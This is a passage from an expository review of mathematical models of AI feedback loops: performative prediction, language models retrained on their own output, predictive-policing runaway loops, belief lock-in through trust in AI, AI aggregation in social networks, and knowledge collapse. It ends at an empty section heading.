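The video service predicts watch times for many videos. Suppose one has a signal of 0.1, another has a signal of 0.05, and both have a gain of 0.9. Their predictions settle at 1 and 0.5. Each prediction is ten times its signal, so the better video is still ahead by the same ratio. Hardt gives the example of a click that depends 90% on how the platform ranks an item and 10% on the item's quality. Repeated retraining eventually ranks the items by quality, even though most of the data reflect the model's own choices.

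If only the order matters, the developer can replace the penalty with normalisation, rescaling all the predictions after each round so that their overall size stays fixed. The list of predictions can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each video. Each round of training adds a short arrow in the direction of the outside signal to a long arrow in the model's current direction. Rescaling stops the long arrow from growing, so the short additions gradually turn it towards the signal. If α is the signal's strength, each round multiplies the tangent of half the angle between the model's arrow and the signal by at most g/(α + g), which is below one however large g is. The only exception is a model that starts out pointing in exactly the opposite direction to the signal.

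Rescaling discards the absolute sizes, so the result ranks the videos but doesn't predict how long anyone will watch them. A ranking is enough for a recommender, but not for a court or a hospital, which needs to know whether a risk is 5% or 50%.

Convergence can also be slow. With a signal of 0.1 and a gain of 1.1, the bound halves in about eight rounds, but with a gain of 10 it takes about 70. If the developer retrained once a year, the early mistakes would last for generations.

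The ranking is reliable only if the gain is about the same for every item. Suppose the better video, with a signal of 0.1, has a gain of 0.5, and the worse one, with a signal of 0.05, has a gain of 0.9 because its viewers are easily led by prominent placement. The better video settles at 0.2 and the worse one at 0.5, so retraining without a penalty can favour whatever responds most to promotion. Hardt's equations allow for differences in gain, and he notes that the stable point may then no longer line up with the signal. A penalty of 0.5 happens to restore the right order here, with values of 0.1 and 0.083, but a developer who doesn't know the gains can't tell how large a penalty is needed.

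### Language models that train on their own text

A language model predicts the next word, or part of a word, from the text before it. With unlimited data, training makes its predictions match the frequencies in the training text. Suppose that a share λ of each new training set comes from the latest model, and the rest comes from people whose writing has fixed frequencies, P*. If the model's own frequencies are P, then

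P(next) = (1 − λ)·P* + λ·P

This is the same one-line loop, with λ as the gain and (1 − λ)·P* as the outside signal. Its fixed point is P*, without the exaggeration in the video example, because the shares λ and 1 − λ add up to one. After t rounds, a fraction λ^t of the initial error remains. With 90% synthetic data, about 35% of the error remains after ten rounds.

Hardt proves that the error vanishes even if the share of human text shrinks over time, as long as the shares add up to infinity over all rounds. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition. If the share instead halves each round, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on, about 29% of the error remains permanently. With no human text, the model doesn't change.

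These results assume that developers discard previous models' data at each round, but they often keep it. Hardt also considers this case, in which the pool only grows. Each new batch of human text is then a smaller share of the pool, and the error falls as a power of the number of rounds, with an exponent equal to the human share of what is added. If each round adds 10% human text and 90% synthetic text, and the initial pool is the size of one round's additions, about 81% of the initial error remains after ten rounds and 52% after a thousand.

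How much this matters depends on the initial pool. If the pool consists of good human text and people still write the same way, there is little error to remove, and keeping old data helps preserve what the model already has right. But if the pool was biased from the start, or people's language has changed since, the old data make it harder for the model to improve.

The ratings stage of chatbot training can break the assumption that a model copies its data faithfully. If that stage doubled the model's deviation from human writing in every round, a synthetic share of 90% would give a gain of 1.8, and the deviation would grow until it hit a limit.

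The assumption of unlimited data also matters, because with finite samples each model passes its estimation errors on to the next. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) shows that the uncertainty in each round depends on the uncertainty in all earlier rounds. In language, rare words can disappear by chance, which is how model collapse begins. Hardt's finding that a model trained only on its own text does not change therefore describes an ideal case.

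### Choosing at random among past models

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, make no assumption about how people respond. They look for a stable mixture, where the developer picks one of several models at random for each prediction, because a single stable model may not exist, as in the example with the jump at one half. Even when one does exist, there may be no known efficient method for finding it.

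Farina and Perdomo's result applies to online algorithms, which update a model as new data arrive. An algorithm's regret is its total error so far minus the total error of the best single model, chosen with hindsight, on the same data. If the loss function has a suitable shape, many ordinary methods, including gradient descent and retraining on all past data, make the regret per round shrink towards zero. Farina and Perdomo prove that if a developer runs such a method for T rounds and then picks one of the T models at random, the resulting mixture is stable to within the regret per round. This is because picking at random reproduces the average of the T rounds, and low regret means that no single model would have done much better on the data from those rounds.

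In the example with the jump, a forecaster who uses only the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1. One who starts at 0 and then averages all past outcomes forecasts 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching 1/2. No forecast could do better here. The forecasts settle even though the outcome in the society they describe still flips between 0 and 1 every round.

The theorem also covers people whose behaviour depends on every model they have used. There, it compares the developer's models with the best fixed model on the data that people actually produced. If the AI has gradually changed what people like, those data already include the change, so a developer can have almost no regret even while the population changes a lot. Farina and Perdomo also cite worst cases where the stable solution has the highest possible error after deployment.

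The result holds for any number of developers. An earlier theorem for several developers required the squares of their individual factors, εβ/γ, to add up to less than one, so ten identical firms would each have needed a factor below about 0.32. This limit does not apply to low-regret methods, so spreading a market over more firms need not make this kind of stability harder to reach.

A company that followed this advice literally would have to keep old versions running and assign users to them at random. Two students with identical records could then get different predictions, which a school might find hard to defend. The number of releases also matters, because each one changes what people do. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), by the same two researchers, examines how few releases and how little randomness are enough. According to Hardt and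 Mendler-Dünner, earlier work found that releasing every update works well when people respond weakly, while collecting more data between releases converges faster when they respond strongly.

### Loops that decide what gets recorded

Unlike the video service, which changes how long people watch, some systems change only what ends up in the data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police force that sends one officer each day to neighbourhood A or B. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B. Each day the force draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the force adds another ball of the same colour. The force aims to patrol each neighbourhood in proportion to its share of crime.

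If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols depends on chance. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split between 0% and 100% is equally likely. Nothing pulls the share back towards one half, and each new ball changes it less as the urn fills, so the share settles without the force ever learning that the crime rates are equal.

Even a slight difference in crime rates eventually sends all patrols in the urn model to one area. With a crime rate of 10% in A and 11% in B, A should get about 48% of the patrols, but in the long run B gets all of them because more patrols lead to more recorded crimes, which lead to more patrols. Lum and Isaac (2016) found a similar effect in an earlier simulation that applied the code of PredPol, a commercial prediction program, to drug crime in Oakland.

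Crimes that residents report are an outside signal, because they enter the data regardless of where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues derived a formula for how much these reports help. For crime rates of 10% and 11%, it gives the following long-run shares.

| Weight on residents' reports | Share of patrols sent to A |
|---|---|
| 100% | 47.6% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 10% | 37.6% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 0% | 0% |

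Even a weight of 1% stops the force from abandoning A altogether, but a large distortion remains. The calculation also assumes that residents of both neighbourhoods report crime equally reliably, and that officers discover crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues call this assumption generous, since there are many reasons to doubt it.

They prevented the runaway by changing the data fed into the program rather than the program itself. The standard statistical correction gives a discovery less weight the more likely an officer was to be there. If A gets 20% of the patrols and B gets 80%, each crime discovered in A counts five times and each one in B counts 1.25 times. On average, each neighbourhood then adds to the data in proportion to its crime rate, so sending more patrols to a place no longer makes it look worse.

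The urn model goes wrong because it counts crimes without dividing by the number of visits. A model of the crime rate per visit would be much less vulnerable, which is why Hardt can allow a model to change how often each kind of case appears in the data, as long as every kind still appears sometimes. Mathematicians call this condition common support. It is necessary because no weighting can recover the crime rate of an area that gets no patrols.

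Language models can have the same problem in a single field. If programmers ask a chatbot instead of asking one another in public, new human text about programming may run out. If it does, a human share of 10% across the whole training set won't correct errors in that field.

### When the AI changes what people want

Hardt's theorems assume an outside signal that the AI can't influence. The signal may change for other reasons, such as a new fashion or a war, and the effect of the AI's starting point still fades if the gain stays below one. His proof compares two loops that start with different models but receive the same signal. If the AI influences the signal, the two loops receive different signals, and the proof no longer applies.

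A small calculation shows what can happen instead. Let x be the AI's output and s what people would prefer, both measured on the same scale. In each round, the AI learns 90% from its own output and 10% from people:

x(next) = 0.9·x + 0.1·s

With fixed preferences at s = 0, an AI that started at 1 would end up at 0. Now suppose that people also move a tenth of the way towards the AI in each round:

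s(next) = 0.9·s + 0.1·x

The gap between them shrinks by a fifth each round, and both end up at 0.5. If people moved only 2% of the way each round, both would end up at about 0.17.

The loop settles at a state that depends on where the AI started. Any state in which the AI and the people agree is a fixed point, so if the AI later changes, both drift and nothing in the loop brings them back.

The developer may not notice that people's preferences have changed. The AI's successive values are 1, 0.9, 0.82 and 0.756, and each change is 0.8 times the one before. Hardt's method would estimate a gain of 0.8 and a steady preference of 0.5, as if people had always wanted that. A society with fixed preferences would produce the same numbers, so the developer would need other evidence to find out what happened, such as records from before the AI or data on people who don't use it.

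A penalty doesn't solve this problem. If the developer adds a penalty of 0.5 on the AI's distance from some value c, both the AI and the people end up at c, whatever people wanted at the start. The penalty that stabilised the video service now gives people's preferences a set point chosen by the developer.

People may also have some preferences that the AI can't change because they come from the body or from experience of the world. Suppose that in each round people move 10% of the way towards the AI and 1% of the way back towards what they would want without it. With no penalty, the loop then has a single fixed point again, at what people would want without the AI. But once the AI and the people have moved away from that point together, the error takes about 140 rounds to halve.

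## Models of people who learn from an AI that learns from them

In the loops described so far, people move towards the AI by a fixed amount, for reasons left unexplained. One reason is that they treat its answers as evidence. That is sensible if the AI has learned from many other people. But its answer may also include what the same person told it earlier, in which case that person counts the same evidence twice.

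Suppose a patient has one reason to think a drug gives her headaches. She tells a chatbot, and its next version learns from the conversation. When she later asks that version whether the drug causes headaches, it answers that patients report them. She takes this as a second, independent reason and becomes more confident. Her next conversation passes on this greater confidence, although nobody has found out anything new about the drug.

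Her confidence follows the one-line loop. Suppose her own evidence is worth one unit, and a fraction g of her confidence comes back to her and she mistakes it for new evidence. If g is one half, her confidence goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and settles at 2, twice what her evidence supports. If g is one, it goes 1, 2, 3, 4 and grows without limit.

### The trust threshold

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) extends this to a whole population. In its model, N agents, one an AI and the rest its users, all try to estimate an unknown number, such as how often the drug causes headaches. In each round, every agent makes a new measurement with some random error. An agent's private belief is the average of its own measurements. Its aggregate belief combines this average with the aggregate beliefs that other agents reported in the previous round. Agents see one another's aggregate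 beliefs but not their private ones, so they can't tell how much of a report is new.

Each belief comes with a precision, a measure of confidence equal to one divided by the variance. An agent that trusts a source at 0.1 treats the source's precision as a tenth of what the source claims. The trust matrix, W, lists how much each agent trusts every other agent, and precision follows the rule

precision(next) = own evidence + W × precision

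The agent's new estimate is the average of its private belief and the reports, weighted by these discounted precisions. The agent is using Bayes' rule for combining independent sources, which is a mistake because the sources aren't independent.

In the case of one AI, the AI trusts each user to a degree λ1, each user trusts the AI to a degree λ2, and users don't talk to one another. The outcome depends on the spectral radius of W, which is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a list of numbers whose proportions it leaves unchanged. If the spectral radius is above one, repeated multiplication by W makes confidence grow without limit, even with no new evidence. Here it equals the square root of (N − 1)·λ1·λ2. Information takes two rounds to travel from the users to the AI and back, so the gain for a full trip is

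g = (N − 1)·λ1·λ2

Everyone's aggregate belief converges to the truth if g is at most one, and has zero probability of doing so if g is above one. With 100 users and trust of 0.1 each way, g is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is at the threshold. The estimates still converge to the truth in this case, but confidence grows with the square of the number of rounds, while the evidence grows only linearly.

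Above the threshold, confidence grows exponentially while each round brings the same amount of new evidence, so the share contributed by each new round shrinks towards zero. For the same reason, Hardt's language model kept part of its initial error when the share of human text halved each round. If g is 1.1, roughly the first 15 rounds of measurements supply half the weight in the final belief, however long the process continues.

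### What "false" means in the theorem

The theorem in Qiu and colleagues' paper holds for aggregate beliefs, which their proof uses to define the error. The printed statement refers to private beliefs instead, but they can't mean that, because a private belief is an average of independent measurements and converges to the truth no matter what anyone trusts. So even in a locked-in population, each user still has private evidence that points to the right answer, but it has almost no weight compared with what the AI reports.

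The theorem also shows only that the final belief is not exactly true, and that belief may still be very close to the truth. In the model, with 100 users and a gain of 1.1, the typical final error is about a fiftieth of the error in a single measurement, because the early rounds pool many measurements. This figure and the other worked figures below are calculated from the published equations. The error is larger if trust is higher, because fewer rounds then affect the final belief, or if the early measurements share a bias. The worst case may be when the truth changes. If the manufacturer altered the drug after the population had locked in, people would go on believing the old headache rate.

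Qiu and colleagues warn against concluding from the threshold that an AI with millions of users needs almost no trust to cause lock-in, because people trust each member of a large group less. A poll of five million people may influence someone less than a private talk with five friends. If the AI gives its users a fixed total weight of one, λ1 is 1/(N − 1) and the gain is λ2, whatever the number of users. Lock-in then happens only if people think the AI is more reliable than it claims to be. The effect of a large user base therefore depends on whether the AI becomes more confident when more people agree, which the theorem doesn't establish.

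### A simulation with 100 language models

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in natural language, using GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to play 100 people with opinions taken from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The same model played an authority that the people consulted and that drew its opinion from theirs. The authority had no knowledge beyond what the model already contained.

The four topics were whether public discourse had made people stupider since Donald Trump's election in 2016, whether population decline is good for the young, whether the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling on political spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after a second cancer diagnosis. In each round, an agent gave its opinion to the authority, which also saw a list of opinions from the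 group and replied with its own. The agent then updated its opinion according to an assigned level of trust. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored every opinion from 0 to 1 on a scale between two extreme positions.

One agent initially believed that Ginsburg's pride had cost her legacy. The authority replied that her decision to stay showed resilience and dedication. The agent, which had instructions to trust the authority slightly more than usual, concluded that her resilience justified the decision. Opinions on this topic began in two camps with an average near 0.5, but after 200 rounds they were clustered tightly around 0.9. The group ended near 0.9 or 0.1 on all four topics, and Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern across eight runs.

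The loss of diversity fits their hypothesis, but the set-up makes that loss hard to avoid. The instructions told the authority to choose one of the existing opinions, and in the published transcripts it sees only five at a time. When agents repeatedly copy opinions from small samples, some opinions disappear by chance and rarely return. The extreme results are even harder to interpret, because the instructions forbade agents to call the issue complex and demanded an unambiguous stance, which pushes them away from the middle. The theorem gives no reason to expect extremes, since its agents settle on an average of early evidence.

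The simulation also includes no fresh evidence, so it can't show whether a group would resist such evidence. It illustrates how opinions might converge through an AI, but it doesn't test the trust threshold. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that evidence is missing and propose adding it in later work. They also looked for a loss of diversity in records of real ChatGPT conversations.

### An aggregator in a social network

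*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies the same circular flow between a population and an AI aggregator, but lets people talk to one another. It builds on a model of social learning that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each person receives one private signal about an unknown number, with random error, and no further evidence. In every later round, each person adopts a weighted average of their contacts' beliefs. If everyone is connected, directly or indirectly, and the exchanges don't fall into a cycle, all beliefs converge to one value.

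The best possible value is the plain average of all the private signals. Society usually misses it because the signals of people who are listened to more get more weight. Repetition adds to the error because nobody keeps track of whether an opinion has already circulated. Acemoglu and colleagues call the distance between society's value and the best one the learning gap.

They then add the AI. In each round it forms an average, m, of people's current beliefs, using fixed training weights that say how much each group counts. Its output, a, changes by the rule

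a(next) = ρ·a + (1 − ρ)·m

Here ρ is the share of its old output that the AI keeps, so a low ρ means fast updating. Each person takes a share β of their next belief from the AI and the rest from their contacts. People's beliefs and the AI's output still converge to a single value. The AI starts with no opinion of its own and can do harm only by changing whose signals count.

Acemoglu and colleagues divide people into a majority and a minority, with members of each group talking mostly to each other. Suppose the majority is two-thirds of the population, and people are 50 times as likely to be linked to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. Then about 1% of what majority members hear comes from the minority, and about 4% of what minority members hear comes from the majority. If the majority's signals average 1 and the minority's average 0, the best answer is 0.67. Without an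 AI, this society settles at 0.80 because the majority's views count for too much.

Now add an AI that gives the majority exactly its fair two-thirds of the training weight. The table shows where beliefs settle.

| Share of each update people take from the AI | AI keeps 50% of its old output | AI keeps 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Majority 40%, minority 10% | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Both groups 25% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
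| Majority 10%, minority 40% | 0.83 | 0.72 |

With fast updating, the AI worsens learning in the first and third rows. In the first row, a third of what the majority learns from the AI comes from the minority, while the minority still learns mostly from its own members, so the minority's view spreads too far. In the third row, the minority hears far more from the majority than it used to. With slow updating, the same AI improves learning in every row.

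### The threshold in speed

A developer doesn't know exactly how segregated a society is or who relies on its AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look for training weights that improve learning over a whole range of segregation and for every combination of reliance by the two groups. They prove that a range of such weights exists when ρ is above a threshold, and that none exist when it is below. The threshold is at least one half, so no weights meet this requirement for an AI that replaces half or more of its output in each round.

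In their explanation, fast updating feeds the network's distortions back to people, while a slow aggregator smooths over many rounds of belief. A simpler explanation is that a very slow AI keeps repeating its first output, which came directly from people's private signals before they had talked to each other or heard from the AI. It therefore preserves evidence that those later influences haven't distorted.

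No new signals arrive in the model, so a slow AI never becomes outdated, and speed has only drawbacks. The model leaves out changes in the facts, such as those during an epidemic, when an AI that gave last year's advice would do badly. A round is also one exchange of opinions between people rather than a fixed period such as a day or a year, so a developer can't use the threshold to decide how often to retrain.

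Fast updating also fails only in the worst case. If the two groups rely on the AI equally, then under Acemoglu and colleagues' formula the final belief lies between society's belief without the AI and the AI's training weight on the majority. Training in proportion to population then helps at every speed. The fast AI in the table would also improve the results in all three rows if people were only five times as likely to be linked to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. The proof assumes that the range of possible societies includes some where this figure is more than 20 times the ratio of majority to minority, although Acemoglu and colleagues say such conditions are sufficient, not necessary.

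They show that if a society's structure is known and fixed, some range of training weights always improves learning. But giving the minority extra weight doesn't always help. When both groups rely on the AI lightly and it gives the majority less than half the weight, learning improves only at intermediate levels of segregation, because a society with little segregation has nothing to correct and in a very segregated one the AI's bias dominates. When both groups rely on the AI equally, too much weight on the majority always harms learning. For a majority of two-thirds, the harm occurs when that weight is above 80%, and it grows with segregation.

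### One aggregator or several

The last part of the model has two topics, and each group has direct evidence about only one. For example, people in a farming region might know about crops and people in a port about shipping. Each topic has its own local aggregator, which trains only on the group that knows the topic. That group also relies on the aggregator more than the other group does. The intended examples of local aggregators are local newspapers and specialised AI models.

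Acemoglu and colleagues prove that local aggregators improve learning on both topics, whatever the speed of updating, and that replacing them with one global aggregator makes learning worse on at least one topic. In their proof, the truth on each topic is 1 and the uninformed group starts with a belief of 0. The global aggregator gives the first group's initial beliefs a weight of w in society's final belief and the second group's a weight of 1 − w. These weights are the same for both topics, so the first topic ends with an error of 1 − w and the second with an error of w. The errors always add up to 1, while under local aggregators they add up to less.

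One group is again twice the size of the other, and links are five times as likely within a group as between groups. Without AI, the errors on the two topics are 0.24 and 0.76. Suppose each topic has a local aggregator that keeps half its output each round, and that it supplies 30% of the updates on that topic for the topic's own group and 10% for the other group. The errors then fall to 0.12 and 0.44. A global aggregator that also reduced the first error to 0.12 would leave the second at 0.88.

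This result depends on defining a "single" global aggregator as one that gives farmers the same weight on shipping as on crops. An AI that learned to listen to farmers about crops and to dockworkers about shipping would be one system to its users, but the model would count it as two local aggregators. The model also assumes that people who know nothing about a topic start at 0 and that others average this in as if it were an informed opinion, whereas real people can say they don't know. The theorem is therefore a good argument against applying one set of weights to everything, but a weaker one against having one AI. Acemoglu and colleagues published the work as a working paper, without peer review.

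### Trust, speed or a single source

In the model by Qiu and colleagues, too much trust causes the failure, and slower updating would not prevent it. Their AI forms its belief afresh from the latest reports in each round. If it instead kept 90% of its old belief, the threshold for failure would not change. The belief would still harden, but more evidence would come in first, because at a gain of 1.1 confidence would eventually double about every 77 rounds instead of every 15.

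In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, trust can't grow without limit, because each person's weights add up to one and the model doesn't include how confident people are. The danger is that the AI redistributes influence in a way nobody intended, and fast updating makes the result sensitive to who happens to use the AI.

The two models also respond very differently to new evidence. If everyone in the second model gave a steady 1% of their attention to fresh, unbiased measurements, beliefs would settle around the truth from any starting point. In the first model, doubling or tripling the number of measurements leaves the threshold unchanged, because people give each new measurement less weight as they grow more confident. The effect of new evidence therefore depends heavily on whether people who rely on an AI stay equally open to it or become less open as they grow more certain. Neither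 model can be used to determine which happens, because each is built on one of the two assumptions.

Having several AIs helps only if they learn from different people. Suppose 100 users divide evenly among ten AIs and each AI learns only from its own ten users. The trust needed for lock-in rises from 0.1 each way to about 0.32. But if every user consults all ten AIs and trusts each as much as before, the AIs look like ten sources while repeating the same users' opinions. The gain is then ten times as high, and the threshold falls to about 0.03. Qiu and colleagues argue that an AI personalised to one user would only shrink the echo chamber to a single person. Their formula suggests that this smaller echo chamber would also be harder to sustain, because one user and one AI lock in only if λ1·λ2 is above one.

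### Relaxing the assumptions

Letting people talk to one another makes lock-in easier in the model of Qiu and colleagues, because they double count one another's beliefs as well. If each of the 100 users gives the other users a total trust of 0.5, the trust needed between each user and the AI falls from 0.1 to about 0.07. A hundred people would lock in even without an AI if each trusted each of the others at slightly more than 1%. Human groups sometimes talk themselves into certainty, but plenty of them also change their minds, so real people must have some protection that the model lacks. They may notice that two friends heard a story from the same person, or stop listening to someone who keeps repeating it.

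This is harder with an AI, whose answer doesn't show whose evidence went into it. Belief propagation, an algorithm that Qiu and colleagues compare with their model, avoids double counting by leaving out of each message whatever came from its recipient. If users talked only to the AI, it could remove the double counting completely by telling each user only what everyone else had found. In practice, its developer would have to know how much of each user's opinion came from the AI, and people who have picked up a word or idea from an AI often don't know this themselves.

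Qiu and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem in which trust varies between users and over time, provided that it changes slowly and the total gain stays above one. The lock-in can be reversed if people's trust in the AI drops enough to bring the gain below one, because the old confidence then fades and private evidence again dominates their beliefs. After 100 trips round the loop at a gain of 1.1, undoing the inflated confidence would take about 90 trips at 0.9.

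A complete break would work much faster. If every user ignored the AI for two rounds in a row, all the recycled confidence would disappear from the model, and the population would start again from everything people had measured so far. This resembles Ashby's remedy of regularly reversing a connection in his machine. A break in real life would achieve less, because people would remember what the AI had told them and its developer would still have the old data.

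Fact-checking could give users the reason to lower their trust. In the model, users never compare the AI's answer with their own measurements to judge whether it deserves the weight they give it. If they did, they would catch large errors quickly but rarely catch small ones. A user would need thousands of her own measurements to detect an AI error one-fiftieth the size of the error in a single measurement. Fact-checking would not lower the gain if it only added evidence without changing anyone's trust.

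Qiu and colleagues also mention AI capabilities that don't come from people. An AI that learned from laboratory results or from checked proofs would have less need to learn from its users' opinions, and a lower λ1 reduces the gain. But users might also trust such an AI more, which would raise λ2. If λ1 halved and λ2 doubled, the gain would not change.

Both models assume that people keep collecting their own evidence however good the AI becomes. If people stop, the supply of independent evidence shrinks. This is how knowledge collapses in the model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026).

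## Models of a shared stock of knowledge

A programmer who tracks down a rare bug by hand usually learns something that would help other programmers, and may write it up on a public forum. A programmer who gets the fix from an AI has less to write up. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu and colleagues model a whole community making this choice, and find that the community can lose almost all its shared knowledge while its AI still gives excellent advice. This can happen even if none of the AI's text returns to it as training data. In the one-line loop, the cause is a shrinking outside signal, s, rather than a high gain.

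*AI and the problem of knowledge collapse* (Peterson, 2025) had already used the phrase "knowledge collapse" in another sense, to mean a narrowing of what people know when they rely on language models, whose output tends towards the centre of their training data.

### Learning as a by-product

In the model, a good decision takes both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. Each person guesses two numbers that stand for these, one the same for everyone and one personal, and a guess is right if it falls within one unit of the truth. In the simplest version, a decision succeeds only if both guesses are right. In the full version, general knowledge can have some value alone, but context-specific knowledge is always worthless without it.

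The shared number moves at random from one round to the next, as markets and diseases change, so knowledge of it goes out of date. The stock of general knowledge, X, is the precision of the community's estimate of that number. In each round a new generation decides how much effort, e, to put into learning. Effort tells people about their own case, which is why they make it. It also produces a little general knowledge, which the community pools and passes on. One person's contribution is too small to affect that person's own results, so nobody makes an effort for its sake. The stock then follows the rule

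1/X(next) = 1/(X + c·e) + v

Here c combines how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces with how many people pool it, and v is the uncertainty that changes in the world add each round. If v were zero, the stock could never fall. The model therefore applies to knowledge that needs renewing, such as how to treat this year's infections, and not to knowledge that stays valid, such as Pythagoras's theorem.

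The AI gives people information about their own case but not about the shared number. The more accurate it is, the less people gain from their own effort. General knowledge raises that gain, because understanding a case is worth more to someone who knows what to do about it. A larger stock of general knowledge therefore leads to more effort, which increases the stock further. The AI reduces effort at every level of the stock.

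### The tipping point

Whether this loop can reduce the shared stock of knowledge to nothing depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% fall in the reward cuts effort by about 2%.

Suppose the stock is already small and then halves. Maintaining the smaller stock takes a quarter of the effort, while the reward for effort falls to about 71% of what it was. At an elasticity of 2, effort halves, which is more than the quarter needed, so the stock recovers. At an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, and the stock shrinks further. The dividing line is an elasticity of 4, where effort falls to exactly a quarter.

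Below that line, every community that starts with some knowledge settles at a single stock above zero, which is lower when the AI is more accurate. Above it, zero is also a stable fixed point. If the AI is not too accurate, a high stock is stable as well, with an unstable tipping point between the two, as in the three-point loop of the first section. A more accurate AI lowers the high stock and raises the tipping point until they meet, and past that accuracy zero is the only fixed point left.

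The table gives solutions to the published equations for two communities. Without AI, each has 90% of the maximum possible stock of knowledge. An accuracy of 1 means that the AI's advice is as informative about a person's case as what the person knows before making any effort. The parameters are illustrative rather than estimated.

| AI's accuracy | Stock, elasticity 2 | Right decisions, elasticity 2 | Stock, elasticity 6 | Right decisions, elasticity 6 |
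|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 90% | 45% | 90% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 47% | 65% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 85% | 47% | 46% | 37% |
| 0.3 | 84% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 64% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 12% | 26% | 0% | 0% |

The second community is fragile well before it collapses. Without AI it recovers from any stock above about 4%, but with an AI of accuracy 0.2 it needs a stock above about 17.5% to recover. The zeros in the table are final values, which the stock takes many rounds to reach. If all effort stopped, a stock of 90% would fall to 47% after one round and 9% after ten.

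The shared stock of knowledge can settle at zero only because everyone in the model learns for the same private reason. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people who live for one round, with no older experts. Anthropologists have found that in every human population studied, about a third of adult women are past childbearing age and still economically productive, and much of their effort goes into the next generation. Robbins argues that senior practitioners do the same for knowledge, teaching and correcting others for reasons that a better AI doesn't remove.

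Such a group adds a constant amount to the stock in each round, so zero is no longer a fixed point. Suppose experts supplied just 1% of the general knowledge that the elasticity-6 community produced before it had AI. With an AI of accuracy 0.3, the stock would settle at about 44% instead of vanishing. Even if everyone else stopped learning, it would stay near 25%, because a small stock needs little new knowledge to maintain it.

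This is a serious objection to the word "collapse", but it depends on the supply of experts lasting. Every senior doctor was once a novice who learned by working through cases. If novices leave that work to an AI, the number of experts may fall a generation later. Acemoglu and colleagues cite work by Enrique Ide on how automating entry-level tasks could interrupt the passing of skills from experts to novices.

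### Why a more accurate AI can make people worse off

In the model, for any given stock of general knowledge, better advice helps the person who gets it, and that person sensibly puts in less effort. The loss falls on later generations, who inherit less general knowledge.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that as accuracy rises, the gain from better advice shrinks, because good advice has little room to improve, while the loss from a thinner stock grows, because general knowledge is worth more when it is scarce. Under a mild condition on what people know at the start, welfare therefore rises to a single peak and then falls. The peak is at an accuracy of about 0.7 in the table's first community and about 0.05 in the second, so almost any useful AI harms the second community.

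The result depends heavily on the assumption that advice is worthless to someone without general knowledge. That is plausible when a person has to interpret the advice, but less plausible when an AI agent does the whole job. For example, a patient who gets the right pill recovers without understanding how it works. The AI, or whoever built it, still needs up-to-date general knowledge, which somebody or something has to produce.

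In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) regard the model's assumption that AI produces no general knowledge as its weakest point. They cite AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are now part of biologists' shared knowledge. They add that an AI can also help a doctor turn a hard case into a published report, so that the same effort adds more to public knowledge.

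The original paper partly addresses both points. In one extension, machines add a fixed amount of general knowledge each round. The stock then never reaches zero, but it still falls as the AI's advice improves. This extension assumes that the machines' research stays constant while their advice improves, which seems unlikely if the same systems do both. In another extension, a more accurate AI also improves the pooling of what people learn. At an elasticity of 6, the stock still tends to zero as accuracy rises unless pooling grows about twentyfold for each unit of accuracy. At an elasticity of 2, the threshold is a factor of about 2.7.

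### What the theorem guarantees

According to Kallel and El Louadi, social media users claimed within days that the paper proved mathematically that human knowledge would be destroyed, and that more precise AI is always worse. These claims omit that the sudden collapse requires an elasticity above 4 as well as an accurate AI, and that some accuracy can be beneficial.

Kallel and El Louadi's correction errs slightly in the opposite direction. They write that with a low elasticity the same mathematics allows capable AI and thriving shared knowledge to coexist, but in the published theorem welfare tends to zero at any elasticity if the AI's accuracy rises without limit. A low elasticity only makes the decline gradual, as in the bottom row of the table. They also describe worsening AI advice as the model's most distinctive prediction and propose to test it, but the AI's accuracy is a fixed number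 in the published equations, so advice that stayed good would not be evidence against the theorem.

They are right that nobody has measured the elasticity of effort. The theorem establishes that a helpful AI can destroy the knowledge its users rely on, and that the outcome depends on the AI's accuracy, this elasticity and the quality of pooling. It gives no reason to think that medicine or programming is past the threshold. Elasticity probably differs a lot between fields, since a doctor has to pass examinations and can be sued, while a hobbyist can stop learning.

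Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams or firms that adopt AI assistants at different times and tracking how much each contributes to public documentation and repositories. A fall in contributions could mean that people had stopped reasoning about problems or had moved the same reasoning into private chats. The fall in activity on Stack Overflow, the programmers' forum, is ambiguous in the same way. The proposed comparison would also measure how contributions respond to AI, whereas the threshold concerns how effort responds to its reward. The threshold depends on the set-up. If a 1% cut in effort reduced its public by-product by only 0.5%, the critical elasticity would be 8.

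### Pooling and the two-phase policy

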